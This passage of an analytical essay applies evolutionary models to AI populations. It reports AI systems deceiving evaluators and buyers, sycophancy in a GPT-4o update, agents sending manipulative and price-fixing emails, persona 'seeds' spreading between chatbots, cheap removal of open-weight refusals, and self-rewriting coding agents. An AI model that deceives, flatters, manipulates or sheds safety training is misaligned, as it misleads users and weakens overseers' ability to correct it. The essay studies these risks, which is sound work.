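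Corner-cutting could also have a smaller advantage than it did in the earlier customer-service example. If corner-cutters leave 1.05 successors each, careful agents leave 1.00, and corner-cutters start at 10% of the population, they make up 10.45% after one generation. The ratio of corner-cutters to careful agents starts at one to nine and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so the two kinds become equally common after about 45 generations, or about eleven years at one generation a quarter.

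Now suppose the vendor retrains every new generation, and retraining turns a fraction c of the corner-cutters' successors into careful agents. The equation becomes

p′ = p · w₁(1 − c) / w̄

and the share stops changing when w₁(1 − c) equals w̄. If c is 2%, this happens when corner-cutters are 58% of the population. If c is above 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%, each corner-cutter leaves fewer than one corner-cutting successor and the habit dies out. So retraining can miss the habit 95% of the time and still eliminate it, as long as it removes the habit faster than clients spread it.

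The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates these two forces:

z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w(z′ − z)] / w̄

Here z is an agent's score for some trait, z̄ is the population's average score, and z̄′ is the average one generation later. An agent leaves w successors, whose average score is z′. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agents with high scores tend to leave more successors. E is the average over all agents in the current generation. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of transmission bias.

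The equation applies to the example if each corner-cutter scores 1 and each careful agent scores 0, which makes z̄ the share of corner-cutters. With c at 2%, selection adds 0.45 percentage points in the first generation and retraining removes 0.21, leaving the share at 10.24%. The share stops changing at 58% because selection then adds 1.18 points per generation and retraining removes the same amount.

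Transmission can also spread a bad habit without selection. Suppose clients had no preference between the two kinds of agent, but retraining accidentally turned 2% of the careful agents' successors into corner-cutters each generation. The habit would reach half the population in about 29 generations, sooner than in the original example. A trait becoming more common therefore does not prove selection. The random control that Pilgrim and colleagues ran in their arithmetic market gives an estimate of the second term alone. In the market that rewarded accuracy, accuracy rose by 57 points, about twice as much as in the control. The control also replaced agents nearly three times as often, so rewriting prompts probably explains less than half of the market's improvement.

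The Price equation holds for any population because it is only an accounting identity. It can't predict the next generation without the agents' fitnesses and the effects of retraining as inputs.

Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) follows from it as a special case. If the trait is fitness itself and successors inherit it exactly, the second term is zero and the equation reduces to

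w̄′ − w̄ = Var(w) / w̄

where Var(w) is the variance of fitness. A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls. In the example without retraining it climbs from 1.005 towards 1.05, which is no comfort to customers, since the rise consists entirely of corner-cutting. With retraining the theorem no longer applies. If all the agents cut corners at first and the vendor then started retraining 2% of their successors, average fitness would fall from 1.05 to 1.029.

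### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

Fisher's theorem works best when offspring closely resemble their parents. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers a case in which each AI designs its successor and one generation may have little in common with the next.

His model starts with an infinite tree of possible programs. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, such as one design 70% of the time and another 30%. A lineage never returns to an earlier design, whereas in DNA a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. People can't change what a program proposes, but they control the computers, so they decide how much computing power to give its successors. That amount is the program's fitness. In each generation, the model multiplies a program's numbers by its fitness and divides the result among the designs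 that program proposes.

In this setting, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to how much its lineage will grow. Suppose people are so impressed by program A that they give it a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. A's lineage triples at once and then stays the same size, while B's grows by a fifth each generation and overtakes A's in the seventh.

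Harris calls a program's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent. It is the geometric mean of the average fitness of the program's descendants in each generation, taken over more and more generations. This mean usually settles on one number, which is 1 for A and 1.2 for B. Economists compare savers with different habits in much the same way. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Where all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however well it did at first.

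The model's assumptions so far do not ensure that fitness rises. If every program proposed only one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness would fall forever and could approach zero, because selection can only choose between designs that some program has proposed. Harris admits that it would be strange for an AI to keep designing worse successors, but notes that a temporary fall might be a necessary step towards a better design.

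He then asks what would prevent a decline. One possibility is that at least a fraction η of each program's successors are as fit as the program itself. This guarantees a minimum for long-run average fitness, but the minimum is low. If η is a tenth, the guaranteed minimum is a tenth of the highest fitness that any lineage can reach, and average fitness can rise and fall indefinitely.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. Suppose the best design that the programs can reach has a fitness of 10. Its locked copies multiply tenfold every generation without deteriorating. The unlocked population grows more slowly, because even its best programs produce locked copies at least a fraction η of the time. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper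 limit, average fitness then converges on the highest reachable value. Nearly all programs end up locked and close to that value, so very few still produce new designs.

When developers keep an old AI model in service after releasing a new one, they do something similar to locking a copy in Harris's mathematical model. The comparison is loose because a locked copy's fitness never changes, while a real AI model's fitness changes whenever customers start to want something else.

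If programs converge on maximum fitness, what people reward matters a great deal. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving their human evaluators. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so deceptive programs are no better or worse at designing capable successors. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both parts then rise to their maximum, because the highest possible total requires both. For example, if capability can contribute 10 and deception 2, the most capable honest lineage grows tenfold per generation, while an equally capable deceptive one grows twelvefold. Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

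This argument is simple, and its result follows quickly from its assumptions. If capability could contribute up to 100 to fitness, the same deception would give an advantage of only 2% per generation, and the deceptive lineage would take 35 generations to double relative to the honest one. If evaluators caught deception often enough for it to reduce fitness on balance, selection would favour honesty by the same reasoning. And if effort spent on deception made programs less capable, capability and deception might not be able to reach their maximum contributions together.

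Harris also proves a more hopeful result. If a program's expected benefit to people depends smoothly on its fitness, and no program can do unlimited harm, the average benefit converges on the expected benefit at maximum fitness. The second condition is harder to meet because a single catastrophic program could outweigh any number of useful ones.

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. The AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to one another. They don't adapt their designs to how people behave, and people don't adapt to them. Programs can't merge or borrow parts of each other's code. Real systems already break the assumptions about communication and borrowing, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared messages and developers borrow from one another. AIs that could watch their evaluators and adjust would presumably deceive them more easily than the programs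 in Harris's model do, but evaluators who learned from experience would also catch deception more easily.

### Simulations of alignment testing

Eicher used simulations instead of theorems to study what happens when people choose AI models by their results on alignment tests. Each simulated model is a collection of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which is how good it looks to the testers, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. A deceptive belief is one that looks good but does harm. The correlation between signal and true value, ρ, measures how well the test tracks what people care about.

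A model's fitness F is the average alignment signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate. The chance that a model becomes a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. When β is 1, a model whose fitness is 0.1 higher than another's is about 1.1 times as likely to become a parent, and when β is 15 it is about 4.5 times as likely. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal.

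In the simplest version, successors were exact copies of their parents, and Eicher ran each setting 50 times. When the test was uninformative (ρ = 0), about 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive, compared with an expected 25% at the start. When the test was perfect (ρ = 1), none did. Stronger selection mostly got the population to its final state sooner and had little effect on what that state was. But this version introduced no new variation, so selection could only choose among the original models, which limited what strong selection could do.

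Later versions drew beliefs from three clusters: beneficial, roughly neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Part of this difference probably existed before selection began. Each cluster is spread out, so some beliefs from the neutral cluster also look good but do harm, and these count as deceptive too.

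Eicher then added mutation by occasionally replacing one of a successor's beliefs with a random new one. Under the strongest selection, average test scores reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. But the models' true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

Eicher tested remedies in the last simulations. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value when used alone. Steadily improving the testers' ability to recognise harm reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both with mutation worked best, reducing the share of deceptive beliefs by 9 percentage points and raising true value without lowering test scores. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so one of the three might be unnecessary.

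The biggest weakness of these simulations is that they don't penalize harm. A model that ruined its customers would leave as many successors as one that enriched them, provided both did equally well on the test. Eicher lists penalties for very harmful beliefs as a future extension. Without them, the simulations describe a market whose customers learn nothing from using the product. That may be close to the truth when harm is delayed or falls on other people, but not when customers notice it themselves.

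### When people or other AIs reward good behaviour

Cowen wanted a model in which people's choices mattered. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, come closest to providing one. Aligned AIs in their model spend part of their resources on helping people, and self-directed AIs spend everything on replication. People can reward the AIs they like with data, hardware or money. If such rewards are large enough, selection favours complete alignment. The condition is

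r × B ≥ k

where k is the share of its resources that an AI gives up by helping, B is the reward as a share of what an AI normally earns, and r is the difference between an aligned AI's chance of getting the reward and a self-directed one's. Suppose people reward 80% of aligned AIs and, by mistake, 20% of self-directed ones. Then r is 0.6, and if helping costs 5%, the reward must be at least 8.3%. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with people's ability to tell the two kinds apart in place of relatedness.

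If people can't tell kind AIs from selfish ones at all, r is zero and selection favours no alignment. This holds even if every AI depends on people to survive, because an AI that makes people richer or healthier also benefits its selfish competitors. Butler hoped that machines would treat us kindly because they need us, but people must also be able to direct their support to the kind machines.

Lo and Zhao found that alignment can survive without such rewards if people help AIs recover from disasters. Copies of an AI share weights and infrastructure, so they may all fail together, and people might restore the helpful ones first. Helping people then works like insurance, and the fastest-growing lineage often helps only some of the time. Suppose disasters strike in 2% of generations and helping reduces growth by 5%. If people can always tell which AIs helped, and AIs can't recover alone, selection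 favours helping 40% of the time. With the same figures, selection favours never helping if people judge correctly less than about 78% of the time, or if AIs can restore themselves at more than about 41% of the rate at which people restore them.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes that people have already lost control and asks whether AIs could restrain one another. His agents farm hops or barley, trade to make beer, and divide the beer between people and their own expansion. Sharing with people therefore slows an agent's growth by design. The agents can read one another's rules, so they can refuse to trade with selfish partners.

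According to his equations, agents that share with people but trade with anyone lose out to selfish agents. Agents that trade only with those who follow all the same rules, including this one, can resist a few selfish newcomers. But if mutations keep occurring, selfish agents will eventually become common enough by chance to take over, and the sharers seldom recover. In a population of ten agents that give away half their beer, the sharers would be in charge only about 0.2% of the time. Agents do better if they share and boycott only when they are in a large majority.

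Chassang also had a language model run 100 farms for 100 rounds. Farms that invested more in expansion took over those that closed. Farms that started with unconditional sharing gave people 14% of all the beer the farms made. Farms that started with the strict trading rule gave 27%, but they refused so many trades that they made 23% less beer. A more flexible rule raised the share to 33%. Sharing still declined over time under every rule.

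Selection may not have caused all of this decline. In each round, the language model had a one in four chance of overwriting one of a farm's ten rule slots. If every slot was equally likely to be chosen, the sharing rule had a 2.5% chance of disappearing each round, and only about 8% of lineages would still have the original after 100 rounds even with no selection. A control that replaced farms at random would help separate the effects of selection and overwriting, but the main experiments don't include one.

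### The cost that the models assume

Models like these can establish conditions and thresholds. Under the worked example's assumptions, retraining eliminates corner-cutting only above 4.8%, a figure that no verbal argument could have produced. The models also show which facts would settle a disagreement. Hendrycks and his critics could agree on every equation in this section and still disagree about the future because they would use different numbers.

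The most important of these numbers is how much human-friendly behaviour reduces an AI's fitness, and every model here takes it as given. Lo and Zhao choose a value for it, Chassang assumes that each barrel of beer made for people leaves one barrel less for expansion, Harris leaves the fitness function open, and Eicher lets true value matter only as far as it correlates with test scores. Small differences in this number can change the conclusion. Suppose retraining corrects 4% of the corner-cutters' successors in each generation. If corner-cutting raises fitness by 4%, it disappears. If it raises fitness by 5%, corner-cutters settle at 16% of the population, and if it raises fitness by 10%, they settle at 56%. Human-friendly behaviour might even raise fitness, if clients notice honesty and pay for it.

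To measure how cutting corners affects demand for an agent, someone would have to give similar clients agents that differed only in whether they cut corners, then count how many more of each kind the clients ordered. If orders varied about as much as random counts usually do, detecting a 5% advantage with reasonable confidence would take more than 3,000 agents of each kind. The result would hold only for clients like those in the experiment.

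## How buyers and users select which AI behaviours spread

In the customer-service example, a client wants complaints settled and sees a resolution rate, but would benefit most over several years from customers who come back. These three often go together, and then it hardly matters which of them determines what the client orders. When they diverge, selection favours agents with high resolution rates, because clients can act only on what they see.

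As a partial exception, harm to buyers can count against a trait even if nobody notices the trait, because an agent that bankrupts its clients loses their orders whether or not anyone works out why. But this process is slow, and it doesn't protect people who never place an order, such as a client's customers whose complaints go unanswered.

Price is the easiest thing for a buyer to see. In an arithmetic market that charged agents for text but not for mistakes, Pilgrim and colleagues found instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator" in surviving prompts. They expect agents with such prompts to do badly wherever buyers check the work, but note that in some fields buyers can't or don't.

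### From a thumbs-up to the next model

Users' opinions enter a model's development at more than one point. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process in unusual detail. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI then tests the finished candidate on mathematics, coding and conversation, and treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. Experts try it out too. Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use it.

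Public rankings influence choices outside the company too. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) chose six models for an experiment in *Evolving Deception* by taking the top three in each of two categories on a leaderboard. Buyers who choose this way give developers a reason to train for whatever the leaderboard measures.

Ratings select among responses during training and help select between whole versions in A/B tests. The selection during training changes the successor model in a consistent direction, which is a transmission bias in the population of models.

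On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

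The new version did well in automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response. By Sunday the 27th the sycophancy was obvious, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

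The A/B test was supposed to catch training mistakes, but like the new reward signal, it relied largely on what people liked at the time. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer in seconds, but the consequences take months to appear, and by then nobody connects them with the rating.

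This is the best-documented case of user approval pushing a model in a direction its developer didn't want. The evidence is limited because the account is OpenAI's own and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI also overruled its users' ratings within days by rolling back the update, much as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But the flattery in this update was blatant, and a version that flattered people only slightly more than the last one might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

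### Whether attachment kept GPT-4o alive

One of Hendrycks's examples of a selfish system is an AI so charming that its owner objects to switching it off. GPT-4o came close to being a real case. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days the company brought it back as an option. It finally retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite a second revolt that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. (OpenAI had undone the April update by then, so the campaign wasn't a demand for that particular version.)

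GPT-4o thus lasted 190 days beyond its first removal. Attachment was only part of the reason. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Many users also objected to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts up to March 2026, but it is similarly limited because it includes only people who used the hashtag.

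When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said it had earlier restored the model because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". By January only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, partly because people who never open the menu use the default model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and losing that position probably reduced its use far more than the campaign to restore it increased it. OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, so it is hard to say that users' devotion kept GPT-4o available longer than other old models.

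GPT-4o's traits may have fared better than GPT-4o itself. OpenAI says the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improvements to personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If so, users' attachment helped pass a style of conversation to successors that almost everyone used, which matters more for evolution than keeping the original available for another six months. But OpenAI was also selecting against part of what made people attached. According to Wu, OpenAI presented lower "emotional reliance" as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o, and in September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, even if the user had picked a specific one.

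*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study from the month of the first removal, warns that companies may keep systems that users are attached to for longer than is technically optimal, and that regulators can act easily only before attachment becomes widespread. The GPT-4o case gives some support to the first concern. Thousands of users protested and one of the largest AI companies reversed its decision, at least for a while, none of which required the model to want anything.

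### Personas that users pass on

Users can spread a model as well as keep it in service. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a possible example. She reported that from about April 2025, some people's chatbots, mostly running on GPT-4o, took on personas with a mystical style and a fascination with spirals. Some of these people then published the persona's manifestos, campaigned for AI rights, and shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.

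If seeds work as described, they could meet the Lewontin conditions without anyone copying a model. Different seeds would produce somewhat different personas, each resembling its source, and those that led people to post would spread. The replicator would be the prompt text, and the interactor would be the persona together with the person who has grown fond of it.

The evidence for this is weak, though. Lopez worked from public posts, so she mostly saw personas whose users post publicly. A persona whose users were content to chat in private wouldn't show up, however common it was. We also don't know how often a seed produced a new persona, or whether people would have posted as much about any intense experience. And similar personas need not be related. GPT-4o had the same training for everyone, so people who asked it similar questions about consciousness might have met similar characters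 even if no one had shared a seed.

An experimenter could test the idea by giving seeds to fresh copies of several models and comparing the results with those from mystical texts of the same length that nobody had shared as seeds. If the seeds produced the persona much more often, that would be evidence of heredity. Evidence of selection would require a further finding, such as that seeds whose personas ask for publicity spread further than otherwise similar ones. The retirement of GPT-4o offers a rougher test. Seeds should still work on other models if the text is what produces the persona, but the personas should have become rare if GPT-4o supplied most of it.

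### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested more directly whether competing for approval makes models less honest. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages, and twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. In a second version called "text feedback", the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions throughout to stay truthful.

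The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version. The other rows give the share of messages that GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged before and after training.

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Gain | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Gain | 3.0 | 4.9 |
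| | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Gain | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Another increased the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

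The results table is less alarming than the abstract. The abstract sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise amounts to three or four more misleading pitches in about a thousand. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of personality, harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism still increased in all of their comparisons, but encouragement of harmful behaviour mostly fell.

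It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competition. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches became hardly more persuasive (a gain of 0.08 points), but misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about nine pitches to fifteen. If misrepresentation rose because lies won customers, we would expect the pitches to have won more customers too. Some of the change may come from noise or from the extra training itself. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help show how much, as the random control did in the arithmetic market.

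El and Zou checked whether real people responded like the simulated ones. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. But these people never received the product, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone and leave a bad review.

In a 2026 experiment, Ying and colleagues had pairs of AI bidders compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and saw the bidders' claims but not their actual abilities. Even when their instructions didn't mention deception, the six models tested told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-round contests. When bidders were allowed to deceive and could revise their strategy after seeing how a contest went, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more.

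Ying and colleagues overstate their results when they call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare newcomers with another strategy can't displace. Each agent revised its strategy only once, and no population evolved. Lying more also didn't always help. In single-round contests, models made more false claims when they were allowed to deceive, but none won more than 12% of the time. The experiment mainly shows what happens when a buyer can rely only on the seller's claims.

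*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents ran rival vending-machine businesses for a year. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices, although their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade this. Agents were more likely to send such emails when stock was low or when they had just received one. Models that made more money when running a business alone were no more likely to send them, which counts against the idea that better models succeed by cheating. But the comparison covered only thirteen models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it doesn't show whether these emails made money.

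### Whether markets select for alignment

Buyers also turn away from AI systems that embarrass them. To support his view that AI is domesticated, Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who thinks AI companies are in a race to the bottom "but, surprisingly, towards better alignment". On this view, a company can't release its next model until it can control it well enough to sell, so competition pushes companies to develop better alignment tools. Rinehart's evidence is that models have scored better on alignment tests over time.

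Buyers do reject some bad behaviour. A bank won't knowingly buy an agent that insults its customers or leaks their data, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update despite fierce competition. Regulators can also penalise bad behaviour. American law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a firm whose agent invents product details could be taken to court. OpenAI has rules of its own, and its system rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train one of its models on election material. They note that no similar rule prevented training models to sell products or attract attention.

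Insurers may have the clearest interest in being able to inspect AI agents. An insurer that covers a hospital's agent pays when the agent fails, so it has reason to charge more for one it can't inspect. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and a model that its developer replaces every few months will have few of them.

But selectors can see a rising test score, which stands in for good behaviour as the resolution rate stands in for settled complaints, and OpenAI's tests of the April update "generally looked good". Better scores are evidence of better behaviour if the tests cover the behaviour that matters and the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. The dishonest emails between vending-machine agents came from leading models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to a company with a large alignment programme. Neither case refutes Rinehart,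 because more capable agents get more chances to do serious harm, so incidents can become worse even while the average model becomes better behaved. But both suggest that progress on tests hasn't yet removed the behaviour people worry about.

Boudry describes today's AIs as so obedient and cooperative that they are "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". This description fits the evidence well. Markets select against faults that buyers notice and dislike, such as rudeness or leaked data. They are much worse at removing faults that buyers enjoy, and they may do nothing about harm to people who aren't buyers.

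### When the customers are AIs

All of this assumes that people choose which AI behaviours spread. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and voters. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests without any AI seizing power, because ignoring people would have few consequences for them. Dafoe made a similar point about governments that no longer depend on their citizens' support.

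AI systems could soon make many purchases themselves. El and Zou observe that if a buyer's assistant reads what a seller's assistant has written, training sellers on simulated customers closely reproduces real sales instead of only approximating them. A seller would then learn whatever persuades the buying model. If a million people use the same assistant, a trick that works on it works against all of them.

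AI buyers might also be harder to fool than people. An assistant could read every transcript that the clients in the customer-service example never opened, or give each agent a thousand test complaints before ordering. What buyers observe would then match more closely what is good for them, and corner-cutting might never start. The GPT-4o client that Ying and colleagues used was easy to deceive largely because they gave it no way to check anything.

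AI buyers may also have preferences of their own. Li and colleagues hid the models' names from the AI that judged their emails, because earlier work had found that language models can favour their own output. A purchasing assistant with that bias would buy more from its own lineage, and that revenue would pay for more assistants like it. The effect would be close to copies helping each other, though no AI would have to intend it.

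As long as people own the assistants, they can replace one that buys badly, if they notice. But their influence depends on their share of spending. Suppose a trait in an AI agent reduces a vendor's sales to people by 10% and increases its sales to AIs by 1%. If people provide 70% of the vendor's revenue, the trait reduces total revenue by 6.7%. Once they provide less than about 9%, the trait increases revenue, and vendors that avoid it for people's sake fall behind those that don't.

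People might still do most of the spending if they owned the AI companies, even if they no longer did the work. Their dividends would then influence the market as wages do now. But shares have value only while courts and governments enforce the owners' claims, and Kulveit and co-authors expect governments to need their citizens less as well.

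## Open-weight models and self-modifying agents as evolving populations

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone can download it, change it and publish the result, which other people can then change again, whereas most buyers of AI products can only choose between finished ones. Many people who publish modified models record which model they started from, so researchers can study inheritance among open-weight models in a way they can't with closed models.

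A published model can have several kinds of offspring. A fine-tune is a copy of the model that has been trained further. A quantised version stores each weight with fewer digits, so it fits on a smaller computer. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that people load alongside the original. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them.

### Merging as recombination

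Suppose one group fine-tunes a customer-service model to speak French and another fine-tunes the same model to handle refunds. Averaging the two models' weights may produce a model that does both, though neither group trained it to. Sexual reproduction can similarly combine useful traits that arose in separate lineages. Merging models can also pass on harmful traits. If the refund model marks unanswered complaints as resolved, the merged model may do so too.

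Averaging models' weights is only roughly like sexual reproduction. An animal gets each copy of a gene from one parent or the other, whereas averaging blends every weight and may weaken a trait that only one parent model had. AI agents might also borrow traits more freely than animals can. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) suggests that an agent could identify an ability it lacked and look for code that supplied it.

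People can use an evolutionary search to decide how to merge models, and Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has developed one such method. The search varies the recipe, such as 70% of one model and 30% of another, perhaps with different proportions in different layers. A computer builds the merged models, scores them on a test, and generates new recipes that resemble the best ones. The recipes therefore have heredity and differ in fitness, but people choose the parent models and the test, and they end the search when they have a model they like.

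### Family trees on Hugging Face

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They built family trees from the tags that developers can add to a fine-tune to name its parent. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantised versions. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. The family has 147 members over five generations. Many families are shallow, with most models descending directly from one base, though a few lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

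Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing their metadata, which includes tags for licence, language and task, rather than their weights. Fine-tunes from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs of models did, which is evidence that these traits are inherited. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because each sibling would differ from the parent by one set of changes and from the other sibling by two. The most likely explanation is that people who fine-tune models tend to make the same changes.

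Some of the measured similarity between sibling models may come from their labels. Siblings carry a tag that marks them as fine-tunes of the same parent, and software often writes their documentation. The researchers found the same general pattern with six measures of similarity, but all six used metadata or documentation, so none shows that siblings behave alike.

Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes followed it, compared with about half expected by chance. Models tended to move from licences with commercial terms or limits on use to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" ones that require modified versions to stay open. Fine-tunes also listed fewer languages than their parents, with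 a strong drift towards English, and their documentation was about half as long.

The researchers interpret these trends as responses to pressures in the environment, such as demand for English-language products. But the trends could also result from transmission bias, since permissive licences could spread this way even if every model had exactly one child. It would be evidence of selection if permissively licensed models had more descendants than otherwise similar restricted ones.

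Which model was most successful might depend on the measure. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most child models, but a detector of explicit images had the most downloads.

The trends also bear on whether open-weight development works like breeding. Boudry expects many different breeders to take AIs in different directions, but thousands of people with no common plan moved models the same way on these traits. Licences and documentation are easy to change, though, so the models' behaviour may have converged less.

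### Whether safety survives in descendants

Licences are the closest thing in these data to a safety-related trait. The licence for Google's Gemma models prohibits some uses, including generating pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When a descendant's licence differs, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such provisions. Documentation, which can warn users about a model's risks, also gets shorter. We can't tell from either change whether the descendants are more dangerous, but both make the original developer's precautions less likely to reach later users.

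Safety training is easy to remove as well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that basic techniques can cheaply stop an open-weight model from refusing harmful requests. The developer can't repair the copies that other people run. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might work better, because the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

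A small loss in each generation could add up. Suppose 2% of fine-tunes lose their parent's refusals and nobody restores them. About 10% of lineages would have lost them after five generations, and 55% after 40. The loss might stay small in practice because many model families are only a few generations deep. Developers can also train a new base model to refuse again.

Selection could speed up this loss or slow it down. Hobbyists may prefer to build on a model that never refuses, while a hospital probably won't. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give the same harmful requests to parent models and their descendants in many model families, then compare how many new models developers built from those that refused and from those that didn't.

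### Agents that rewrite themselves

People make most of the changes to open-weight models, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that change their own software. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests it.

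The process starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance and existing children lower it, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to create a child.
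3. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The agent software varies, but the underlying model's weights stay fixed. A child agent has its parent's code plus a new feature. Weak agents can stay in the archive because a feature that looks useless now may help a later descendant.

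Over 80 rounds, the agents' success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and a way to review their own work.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without the archive, in which each agent could only build on the latest one. This is close to transmission without selection, because the lineage changes without any choice among variants. This version did worse than the full system, so selection probably contributed to the improvement. A version in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse, which suggests that later agents had become better at improving agents.

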